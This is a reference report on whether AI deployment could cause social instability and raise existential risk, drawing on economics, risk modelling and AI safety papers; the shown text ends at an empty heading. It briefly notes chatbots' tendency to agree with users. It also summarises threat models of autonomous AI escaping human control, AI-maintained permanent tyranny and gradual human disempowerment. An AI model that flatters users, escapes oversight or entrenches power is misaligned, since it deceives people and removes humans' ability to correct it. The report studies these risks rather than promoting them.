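# AI deployment, social instability and the long-run stability of civilisation

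## What the terms mean and where the worry comes from

Economists, political scientists and artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers all study how AI affects societies. One hypothesis in their literature combines two claims. The first is that wide use of AI could destabilise societies, for example by removing livelihoods or making public information untrustworthy. The second is that a destabilised world is more likely to suffer a collapse from which civilisation would never recover. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second, and the evidence for them differs considerably in quality.

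### Deployment, instability and collapse

Deployment means putting an AI system into real use by people, firms or governments, as distinct from training it or doing research on it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it in almost the same way, as putting a system into operational use in real-world settings. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also included in its definition the larger context in which a deployed system operates. Social effects such as displaced clerks or misled voters arise only once a model is in use, and they depend heavily on that context. When a bank uses a model in its loan department, for example, the outcome depends on the bank's rules, the borrowers and the courts as much as on the model. Deployment does not require public release, so a company that lets an unreleased model write its own software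 has deployed it.

Social instability occurs when a society's institutions lose acceptance or capacity. Its signs are riots, political violence, falling trust and governments that cannot act. Most countries have been through a period of it, and most came out with their courts, schools and tax offices still working.

Civilisational collapse is much rarer and much worse than social instability. It is a large, lasting and widespread loss of population, state capacity (a government's ability to tax, police and provide services) and economic complexity (the range of specialised trades and goods an economy can support). Scholars disagree about which historical cases count. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter used the term only for a substantial loss of social and political structure within a few decades, with the fall of the Western Roman Empire as the best-known example, while other writers argue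 that even Rome was transformed more than it collapsed. Terrible instability can fall short of collapse. Some regions of the Holy Roman Empire lost as much as 70% of their people during the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, but they recovered. Trading societies in the tropics suffered little harm in the same century.

An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It could take the form of extinction, a collapse without recovery, or a permanent bad order, such as a worldwide tyranny that no later generation could remove. No recorded collapse qualifies, since people elsewhere carried on and new states usually replaced the ones that fell.

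The idea of an existential risk factor connects these terms. It is a condition that raises the probability of existential catastrophe without itself being one, and the philosopher Toby Ord has expressed it as a formula. Social instability may be such a factor. For example, a government paralysed by riots may fail to contain an epidemic or keep to an arms treaty, and the epidemic or a war would then be the direct cause of the deaths. The worry about AI deployment therefore rests on the belief that unemployment or a flood of fake videos would leave societies less able to survive a threat that could end humanity, even if neither could end it alone. The link from instability to existential catastrophe is hard to check because instability has occurred countless times and has never yet led to one. History offers plenty of data on how often societies break down and recover, but no direct data on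 this link, which matters most to the long-run argument.

### Five routes from deployment to instability

AI systems could take over tasks faster than the workers who did them can find other work, and people who lose income and standing may turn against the institutions that allowed it. To assess how vulnerable an occupation is, economists measure its AI exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could do or substantially speed up. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues cite one estimate that 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging economies are highly exposed.

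Unjust automated decisions can also lead to social instability. Governments and firms use algorithms to help decide who gets a benefit, a loan or a school place. If these decisions are unfair to a group across a whole country, and its members have nobody to appeal to, they have reason to stop accepting the authority behind them.

AI can degrade public information because it makes false or personalised text, audio and video cheap to produce, and because chatbots make errors and tend to agree with users. Citizens who no longer agree on the facts may find it harder to accept an election result they dislike.

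If armies, banks and power companies hand fast decisions to AI, the result could be shocks in war, finance or infrastructure. One error, or several systems reacting to each other, could turn into a crisis before a human can step in. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that evidence on how AI systems interact with institutions such as the financial system is still sparse.

The remaining route is concentration of power. Control over the most capable systems could give a few firms or officials a lasting advantage over rivals, voters and courts. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety Report, complained in a Transformer interview (*Yoshua Bengio*) that monopolies and politicians who use AI to tighten their hold on power get too little attention.

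This last route fits the scheme awkwardly, because a regime in firm control can look very stable. It is still worth including because attempts to seize or keep such control often provoke unrest, and because a permanent bad order would count as an existential catastrophe even without a collapse.

All five routes appear in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), which sorts the large-scale risks described in 86 academic documents, selected from an initial 1,781, into 13 categories. The routes fall under headings such as economy, discrimination, information, warfare, security and power. Other categories, such as harm to the environment, bear less directly on unrest. The review records what academics had written but does not assess whether it was plausible, so a risk's inclusion is evidence only that scholars are concerned about it.

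Uuk and colleagues also observe that risks of this kind rarely have a single source and tend to accumulate rather than arise suddenly. The routes can reinforce one another. People in a town that has lost its main employer are more receptive to a false story about who is to blame, and a government that has lost trust over an unfair benefits algorithm will have trouble correcting the story. Theories of polycrisis start from such combinations, in which interacting harms do more damage than they would separately. In a related hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them.

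### How the worry took shape

People have long feared that machines would destroy work. *Global AI Ethics* (Hagerty and Rubinov, 2019) specifically links modern AI to social instability. For this review, a team of social scientists read more than 800 articles and monographs in over a dozen languages, focusing on fourteen countries. Research in the United States had found that AI-driven technologies tend to entrench social divides. The reviewers concluded that this happens worldwide and that low- and middle-income countries may be more vulnerable to it. They added that any amplification of inequality can increase social instability and put entire societies at risk.

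That addition is an inference from inequality to unrest, and it went beyond what the research on AI could support. Hagerty and Rubinov acknowledged that they had found little systematic work on the social effects of AI anywhere, so they used evidence about what they called proxy technologies, including social media, mobile phones and surveillance cameras. Their review also predates the chatbots that most people now mean by AI. It is best read as an early and reasonable guess about where to look.

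Four years later the concern reached some of the most prominent people in the field. In October 2023, 25 researchers, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kahneman, circulated a short paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published the following May (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). They write that advanced AI, if people do not design and deploy it carefully, threatens to "amplify social injustice, erode social stability" and weaken the shared understanding of reality on which society rests. They also mention automated warfare, mass manipulation and the danger of AI in the hands of a few powerful actors, so a single paragraph covers most of the five routes.

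The paper covers this only in a short paragraph, though. Its warning about extinction concerns autonomous AI systems that escape human control, and it does not connect riots or unemployment to the end of humanity. It does explain why AI might be deployed faster than is prudent. Once AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies may feel forced to use it widely and cut back on human checking, or lose to competitors that do.

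The International AI Safety Report grew out of the summit that governments held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. In its chapter on systemic risks, Bengio and colleagues define these as risks that result from widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. That is almost exactly the subject of this reference report, but the chapter covers only labour markets and human autonomy (people's capacity to form and act on their own beliefs and goals). They deliberately narrowed the edition's scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which excluded bias, a topic the 2025 edition had covered. The 2025 glossary also included social disruption among its examples of a "hazard", but the 2026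 examples are loss of life and injury.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues consider the possibility that many small losses of individual autonomy might add up across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold and affect society as a whole. They call this "highly speculative". Seven years after the 2019 review, they report that researchers still lack methods to detect or measure such effects.

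### How widely people use AI

Any of these effects could now reach a very large number of people. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people used the leading AI systems every week in late 2025. Microsoft's regular estimate of AI use covered 147 economies in its September 2026 edition, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). Microsoft estimated that 18.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the second quarter of 2026, about one percentage point more than in the previous quarter. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports that the average was 28.8% in the global North and 16.2% in the global South, and that the gap had widened. The share was 64.3% in Singapore and 33.0% in the United States.

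These figures are approximate. Microsoft derived its 2025 estimates largely from anonymised data on Windows users, adjusted for computer ownership and phone use. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that 46% of American workers were using general-purpose AI by the middle of 2025, up from 30% the previous December. That is well above Microsoft's figure for the whole US working-age population a year later. Counting users also gives the same weight to someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a firm that has handed its accounts to AI agents. The second kind of use probably matters more for social stability, but the headline figures do not show it separately.

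### What each kind of evidence can show

A theory sets out steps by which one thing could lead to another. If the steps are coherent, the theory shows that the outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Economic models and computer simulations add numbers and precision, but they too show only what follows from their assumptions.

Complexity Science Hub's *Experts Urge Complex Systems Approach to Assess AI Risks* describes how the complexity researcher Dániel Kondor and co-authors studied unfair algorithms using both a simulation and a real case. They simulated a social network of 2,000 members, 30% of them from a minority, in which people tended to link to members of their own group. In each round, the program cut five links at random and replaced them with new ones that favoured members who already ranked high, roughly as a recommendation algorithm might. After 60 rounds, the minority's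 share of the top-ranked tenth of members had fallen from 23.4% to 21.8%. Feedback between an algorithm and human choices can therefore push a minority down the ranking without anyone intending it. However, the drop was small, and the simulation doesn't show whether this happens in any real network, or how fast.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, an algorithm set school grades in the United Kingdom using statistics on earlier years' results. About 40% of students received lower marks than they could reasonably have expected, and pupils from disadvantaged communities suffered most. Unlike a simulation, this case provides evidence of harm to real people. It also helps explain how the harm came about. The designers had worried about grade inflation, whereas teachers worried about the lasting effect of a grade that was too low. However, one case cannot show how often algorithms of this kind do such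 harm.

Experiments are better at identifying causes, because when chance decides who gets which treatment, a later difference between large groups is very likely due to the treatment. In one randomised experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, 2,784 people labelled data with AI help, and they were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. That is a solid finding about people doing that task, but effects can be smaller outside the laboratory. In studies of AI's effect on workers' output, the gains are usually 20% to 60% under controlled conditions and 15% to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces.

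Several kinds of real-world evidence fall between the experiment and the case. Natural experiments use a real event that affected some people and spared others nearly by chance, and they can establish causes across whole towns or regions when the comparison is fair. Employment records and surveys often cover an entire country and show what changed and for whom, but seldom why. For example, hiring of young writers can fall because of AI or because interest rates rose. History shows how whole societies behaved under strain, including the worst outcomes, but the machines and institutions were different then, so readers have to judge how much still applies.

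Randomised experiments give the strongest evidence on whether AI caused a particular change, followed by natural experiments, then records and surveys, then cases and historical parallels, and finally simulations, models and theories. The order is nearly reversed when methods are ranked by how much they can cover. A theory can cover the entire path from a lost job to the end of civilisation, while an experiment covers a few thousand volunteers and a single task. Researchers cannot run randomised experiments on societal collapse, so the strongest methods are available only for the early steps on that path.

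The records would improve with time, but waiting for them is risky. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave their societies exposed if they wait. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, from July 2026, similarly concluded that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but that this evidence may become conclusive too late to be used.

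## The case for giving long-run stability weight in AI decisions

Governments and companies that deploy AI before the evidence is conclusive have to weigh a small, uncertain chance of a very large loss against benefits that are often plain. The argument for counting long-run stability in that decision has five steps:

1. People who will live in the future matter morally, even though they do not exist yet.
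2. A lasting collapse would cost them very much.
3. Social instability raises the probability of a lasting collapse or another existential catastrophe.
4. Decisions about deploying AI change how likely social instability is.
5. People who make those decisions should therefore count the change in long-run risk among the costs.

A health ministry could give weight to long-run stability and still bring in a system that puts thousands of medical secretaries out of work, because it judged the lives saved to be worth more. The long-run harm is the product of how much the decision changes instability, how much instability changes existential risk, and how much a catastrophe would destroy. If any of these is close to zero, the harm is too.

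### Measuring a risk factor

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord measures a risk factor by the existential risk that would vanish if the factor were at its lowest level:

contribution of a factor = P(catastrophe | present level) − P(catastrophe | lowest level)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given". One advantage of this measure is that it combines all the disasters instability could lead to in a single figure, so nobody has to predict which one would happen.

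The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose that existential risk over the coming century is 2.5% if the world stays fairly calm and 3% if it goes through high instability, and that the chance of high instability is 20%. Total risk is then 2.6%, and instability contributes 0.1 percentage points on Ord's measure. Now suppose a very large deployment, such as the automation of most office work within a few years, raises the chance of high instability by 10 percentage points, to 30%. Total risk rises to 2.65%, so the deployment has added 0.05 percentage points, or a 1 in 2,000 chance of an existential catastrophe.

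Nobody knows the real size of that half-point gap, which should include only the risk caused by instability itself. A century with a lot of unrest might also have dangerous new weapons, and some of the extra risk would then exist even without the unrest. Similarly, the 10 points should include only the difference that the decision makes. If a rival would have sold the same product a month later, one company's restraint changes very little. A deployment may also lower existential risk, for instance by helping doctors spot an epidemic early, and the calculation should include any such reduction.

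### Would a collapse be permanent?

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought a war that kills everyone would be many times worse than one that kills 99% of humanity, because it would also prevent everything the survivors and their descendants might have done. As 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out, anyone who agrees with Parfit has to care a lot about the odds of recovery. If survivors nearly always rebuild, a collapse is still appalling for the people who go through it, but it would mostly delay what later generations do rather than prevent it.

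Luisa Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, considers three hypothetical catastrophes. In the mildest, half of humanity dies but the roads, power lines and climate are unharmed. Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere in this case. Even if it did, she expects that existing supplies would carry some survivors through a "grace period" of one to ten years, in which they could learn to farm and hunt. She considers extinction within a generation exceedingly unlikely in this scenario, very unlikely if 90% of people die and a nuclear winter follows, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% die, leaving 800,000 alive. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only once the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000.

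Much of this optimism comes from expecting survivors to live in scattered groups. If 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the same assumption gives 45%, but Rodriguez finds it hard to believe that a group of that size would be so likely to die out. These figures treat the groups' fates as independent, so extinction would be more likely than they suggest if a winter or a disease reached every group.

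Survivors would also have to rebuild, and Rodriguez considered whether they could in a rough draft from 2019 and 2020, which she published more than two years later with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. Farming began independently in several regions after the last ice age, so she expects that people would invent it again. The industrial revolution is harder to judge because it happened only once, and scholars disagree about whether ancient Rome or Song-dynasty China came close to one. Survivors would have books and old machines to learn from, and Rodriguez guessed that a full recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions. She took the yearly chance of natural extinction to be 1 in 870,000, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. Combining these figures, she estimated the chance of recovery at between 97% and 99.99%.

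Those percentages are less certain than they look. They give the chance that no natural disaster kills the survivors before they finish rebuilding, but they assume that the survivors would eventually finish and they leave out the risk of a second war. Rodriguez now considers long stagnation somewhat more likely than she did, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for a very long time. A Happier World, a video channel that summarised William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, notes that easily reached coal is running out and that 80 million survivors would struggle to industrialise without it. Jehn (2024) divides the path from foraging to industry into three stages and stresses that any estimate of their length can only be rough.

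In a comment on the channel's script summarising his 2023 chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk*, Haydn Belfield says that extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely, though he does not rule them out. He thinks it more important to ask which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world, since they could be much worse than today's.

The simplest stability argument, that unrest leads to permanent collapse, is therefore weak. Most unrest does not come close to causing a collapse, and humanity would probably recover from one. A narrower version is still plausible. An unstable world may be worse at preventing the few events that could kill nearly everyone, such as a war with engineered diseases, and the people who rebuild after a collapse may set up a bad order that lasts. The half-point gap in the example should cover only these dangers.

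### How much is the future worth?

Many people who worry about existential risk think the future is so valuable that even a tiny reduction in risk outweighs almost anything else. They also believe the risk is high. Ord, for example, puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that these two beliefs are hard to reconcile.

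Thorstad starts from a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance that humanity gets through the next n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, the expected value of its future is only four times that of the present century, compared with 999 times at a risk of 0.1%. Reducing this century's risk is worth less when the risk is high, because humanity probably won't last long anyway. If v is the value of one century, lowering this century's risk from r to r − f is worth fv/r. Someone who puts the risk at 20% per century should therefore value the same reduction at a hundredth of what it is worth to someone who puts the risk at 0.2%.

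The same arithmetic gives a cost for the made-up deployment, which adds 0.05 points to this century's risk:

| Existential risk per century | Expected future, in centuries | Cost of adding 0.05 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 4 | 3 months |
| 2.5% in every century | 39 | 2 years |
| 2.5% in this century, 0.1% afterwards | 975 | 50 years |
| 2.5% in this century, 0.01% afterwards | 9,750 | 500 years |

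A loss of two years is equal to all the good humanity now gets in two years. On Thorstad's model, the long-run loss is still large for a single decision, but it becomes small enough to compare with ordinary benefits.

Thorstad also tests assumptions that might make the future more valuable. If the value of each century rises steadily, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as this one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half the present century. If value rises with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. Lowering the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of a century.

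The assumption that most strengthens the case for weighing long-run stability is that the danger will soon pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a young technological civilisation goes through a "time of perils" and becomes much safer if it survives. If risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century from then on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. But if the perils last 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of one century, because humanity would almost certainly perish before reaching safety.

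Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk unconvincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how wisdom would reduce the risk by that much. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, but in his model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the risks that worry most pessimists come from new technology.

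Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, agrees that humanity's long-run prospects look poor unless something changes radically, and considers whether settling space could be that change. A single disaster would be unlikely to kill everyone if people lived on many worlds, just as it would be unlikely to kill every scattered group of survivors on Earth. Advanced AI might also end the time of perils, for example if it let a single authority manage every other risk. Thorstad leaves that possibility aside as too large for one paper, which is a considerable gap for decisions about AI.

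In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad warns against confusing the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over the whole future. The deployment in the example adds 0.05 points to one century's risk, but less to the chance that humanity *ever* suffers a catastrophe, because a later disaster might have destroyed the same future anyway. The costs in the table allow for this but still vary by a factor of 2,000, mostly because they depend on guesses about existential risk in centuries for which nobody has data.

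### The cost of waiting

Deploying AI more slowly also has a moral downside. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how many lives humanity forgoes for each year it delays settling other stars. The number is enormous, but he concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small fraction of what they offer, while an existential catastrophe loses all of it. He wrote that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. At that rate, avoiding the 0.05 percentage points in the example would justify a delay of half a million years.

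Few voters would accept a policy justified this way. The argument assumes that the future will be vast and fairly safe, which Thorstad disputes. It also gives possible people as much weight as people alive now, while person-affecting views consider only the interests of people who already exist.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes up a person-affecting view and reaches a very different result. The working paper concerns when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. In the simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch they would have about 1,400, the life expectancy of someone who kept a healthy 20-year-old's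 death rate for ever. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If safety work keeps reducing the danger, it can pay to wait, and Bostrom derives the best waiting time t:

t = (1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of a launch today, s is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about eight months when today's risk is 20% and a little over nine years when it is 50%. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best plan is often to move quickly until a system is ready and then pause for some months or a few years, because researchers can learn most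 about safety once they have the real system to test.

Bostrom treats instability as a reason to keep the pause short. He expects that AI systems just short of superintelligence could make the world more dangerous, for instance by upsetting political processes or setting off a major war, and each year of waiting would then lead to more deaths. But his model also gives a reason to avoid destabilising uses of those weaker systems. The benefits he counts come mainly from curing ageing and disease, and automating a call centre next spring instead of three years later does little to bring those cures about, except perhaps by helping to pay for research.

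Attempts to slow AI down can also cause instability. Bostrom warns that a pause could cause a recession in which people fight harder over limited resources. A pause could drive AI work into the military, or require so much enforcement that the state moves towards totalitarianism. Ord counts global economic stagnation among likely risk factors, though slower growth might also slow the arrival of dangerous technologies.

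Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic expected people to quote its calculation as vague support for going faster. A reply said that the person-affecting stance may be one component of a more plausible view, and that Bostrom would not endorse that stance all things considered.

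Delay is risky even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival, since other existential risks continue in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent from AI. In this model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. The economist Charles Jones has weighed faster growth against extinction risk in a similar way.

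Stability matters even if people now alive take priority, because wars and breakdowns kill them too. If the catastrophe in the example came soon and killed everyone, an extra 0.05 percentage points of risk would mean about 4 million expected deaths among the world's 8 billion people, roughly as many as now die in 24 days. On this view, a deployment could justify the added risk if it brought cures for ageing and disease forward by a month, but not if it only made advertising cheaper. Someone who gives future people full weight would demand a much larger benefit, unless they thought, like Thorstad's pessimists, that humanity has few centuries left.

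### Stability under a tyranny

A society can be stable because a tyrant has crushed every opponent, so stability is not good in itself. In the past such regimes ended when the ruler died, the heirs wanted something else, officials rebelled or a foreign army invaded. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove these weaknesses. AI systems do not age, and they could preserve a regime's goals exactly by keeping many copies and checking them against each other for errors. They could also do the work of soldiers and officials, who might otherwise refuse orders. Finnveden and colleagues think that such institutions could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if no outside rival were strong enough to intervene.

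Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes further ways power could become permanent. Better forecasts would make rulers less likely to lose control by mistake. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds them first might keep them indefinitely. All of this concerns what advanced technology would make possible and gives little indication of how likely anyone is to build such a regime.

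Treating fewer riots as progress can be a serious mistake, because a policy that reduces unrest can also raise existential risk. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a government uses AI to find and jail every protest organiser. This makes high instability 10 percentage points less likely, which lowers existential risk by 0.05 points. But the system also raises the chance of a permanent tyranny, which is itself an existential catastrophe, by 0.2 points. Total existential risk therefore rises by 0.15 points, even though every index of unrest improves.

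Ord's idea of existential security is a better guide to long-run stability than the absence of unrest. *What is existential security* quotes his definition, a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". A world under permanent tyranny is not secure in this sense, because the catastrophe has already happened. The post also explains that a low yearly risk is not enough, because even a very small risk makes a catastrophe practically certain if it continues forever. Security therefore depends on the total risk across all time.

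Risk stays low only if some institutions last, but the people who design them could lock in their own mistakes. The case for giving stability weight is most defensible if stability means a society's lasting ability to withstand shocks and correct its errors, including by removing its rulers. Strikes, lawsuits and lost elections can be disruptive, but they are often part of that ability. On this definition, an AI deployment that left voters unable to remove officials would be destabilising even if nobody protested.

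People will disagree about which institutions deserve to last and how much weight future generations should get. *Democratising Risk* argues that scholars of existential risk should state their moral and empirical assumptions openly and make the field's judgements more democratic. This advice is especially relevant to lock-in, because a small group that settled these questions for everyone would already have some of the power that makes lock-in a concern.

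## Theories of how social harm could grow into collapse

Societies usually recover from mass layoffs, unjust officials and widespread propaganda. Anyone who thinks AI could turn such harms into an existential catastrophe therefore has to explain why they would grow instead of fading, and why nobody could stop them or rebuild afterwards. Several researchers have tried to explain this since 2022. Some describe a single harm that keeps recurring, others describe several harms that worsen each other, and one group describes people losing influence so gradually that it might never look like a crisis.

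### Harms that repeat, and harms that weaken defences

*Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) starts from the finding that models trained on biased data often make decisions even more biased than the data. For example, if a court uses a model to predict which prisoners will reoffend, and the model overrates the danger from one group, its members get longer sentences, which make it harder for them to return to ordinary life. More of them then reoffend, and the next version of the model, trained on those records, rates the group as dangerous.

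In this loop a model's wrong predictions can become correct. Equalised odds, a common test of fairness, checks that the model flags the same share of future reoffenders in every group, and the same share of people who will not reoffend. A retrained model could pass that test and still flag far more people from the group in which earlier sentences had caused people to reoffend.

Bohdal and colleagues describe the growth of bias with a toy formula in which each round of training multiplies the bias by an amplification rate, β. If β is 1, the bias stays the same, and if β is 1.1, it reaches about 2.6 times its starting level after ten rounds. A person may also encounter biased models in hiring, lending, medicine and schooling, where one bad result makes the next more likely. Institutions may keep using a model known to be biased because they have built their software around it or cannot find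 staff to do its work. The people it harms then have reason to protest, and some may turn to violence if protest fails.

The claim that unfair algorithms breed resentment has some support, since they have caused political crises such as the Dutch benefits scandal. The claim that bias compounds is more doubtful. Bias cannot grow exponentially forever, because a rejection rate, for example, cannot exceed 100%. β can also stay above 1 only if no auditor, court or journalist ever intervenes. The evidence for amplification comes from comparing models with their training data, which is weak evidence of what happens over many generations of deployment. Bohdal and colleagues themselves call for a new science of repeated bias amplification.

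Their argument also relies on other sources of strain to explain how protest could turn into something worse. Their example is Syria, where a severe drought may have contributed to the 2011 uprising and the civil war that followed. They suggest that if biased AI and climate change put many countries under stress at the same time, civil wars could endanger civilisation. They give this step only a few sentences, and it is by far the weakest part of the argument.

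An AI harm could also matter without growing at all, if it left people less able to deal with a separate disaster. This is how Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, apply the idea of an existential risk factor. They draw a diagram with arrows from present and near-term AI, through its effects on power and information, to dangers that could end humanity's potential. The main arrows are these:

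| What AI affects | What follows | Danger that increases |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states | AI arms race | Uncontrolled general AI; neglect of other dangers |
| Rivalry between states | War between great powers | Nuclear and biological weapons |
| Social media | False beliefs, changed collective behaviour | Pandemics, climate change, poor political decisions |
| State power over citizens | Mass surveillance | Permanent repressive regime |
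| Company power over states | Lobbying | Poor political decisions |
| Abilities of malicious users | Design of new pathogens | Pandemics |
| Energy use | Carbon emissions | Climate change |

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram includes cyberattacks only because they make states more hostile to each other. It omits unemployment, since they deal with power and information.

The causal link from social media to pandemics is the easiest to picture. A government can contain a disease only if most people go along with quarantine, masks and vaccination, and conspiracy theories about vaccines spread widely during Covid-19. Similar theories could kill far more people during a much deadlier epidemic, even if AI played no part in creating the virus.

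Rivalry between states affects five of the six dangers in the diagram and surveillance only one, so Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively rank rivalry as the more important subject for research. They rightly call such readings "speculative at best". The number of arrows doesn't show how strong each one is. For example, a high chance of permanent tyranny could outweigh slight increases in several other dangers.

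### A crash after long decay, or no crash at all

Much of the older writing on existential risk from AI describes a sudden event, in which a superintelligent system with the wrong goal takes over the world's resources. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and also proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The trigger can be fairly modest, because the damage depends mainly on how fragile society has become.

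She illustrates this with a story set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the story, AI assistants feed people personalised propaganda, and criminals break into homes through networked fridges and mirrors. Governments watch nearly everyone. Automation has removed almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, while companies have resisted the taxes needed to fund a proper basic income. The richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

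In this scenario, civilisation is still intact when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, health and communication systems fail, and people riot. Order is harder to restore because years of fabricated news have left people unwilling to believe officials. Governments are too occupied with domestic crises to help one another, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and the damage may become impossible to undo.

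Kasirzadeh offers this scenario as a thought experiment and gives no probabilities. A scenario with this many details is less likely than any one of its parts. She addresses the objection that earlier civilisations fell without ending humanity's prospects, replying that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted supply chains and daily life everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly but poor evidence for permanent collapse, because the world recovered and the same connections carried vaccines and money. Kasirzadeh gives a reasonable explanation of how a collapse could become worldwide, but not of why the survivors would never rebuild.

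*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to collapse that does not require a crash. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and also without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken.

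About 60% of US income has long gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Because people have wages to spend, firms can profit by producing what they want. If wages dwindle and nothing replaces them, firms will produce for whoever has the money. People might stay comfortable but lose their influence over the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

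Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, because only living people could spread it. If AI systems wrote and passed on most ideas, even an anti-human ideology might keep spreading.

The closest precedent for AI's effect on the state is a country funded by oil revenue. Its government depends less on taxpayers and has less need to listen to them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have the same effect. Governments with automated forces would also no longer have to worry that soldiers might refuse orders, and good enough surveillance could let a state break up a protest movement before it formed. Revolution might then stop working as a last resort for people whom every other institution has failed.

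Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy state to rescue people from a hostile economy moves the problem somewhere else. If the government replaces lost wages with a basic income, citizens come to rely for their living on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Competition between firms and between countries makes it hard to change course.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample to the idea that political power follows economic usefulness. They do little paid work but still have a great deal of political influence because they vote. But they live in countries that need everyone else's work, and most workers expect to draw a pension one day. There has not yet been a democracy that needs hardly anyone's work, so the theory's central claim is hard to test.

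Economic growth could stay high and crime low throughout the decline, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking other measures, such as labour's share of income, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and whether laws are still simple enough for people to understand.

### How separate harms could combine

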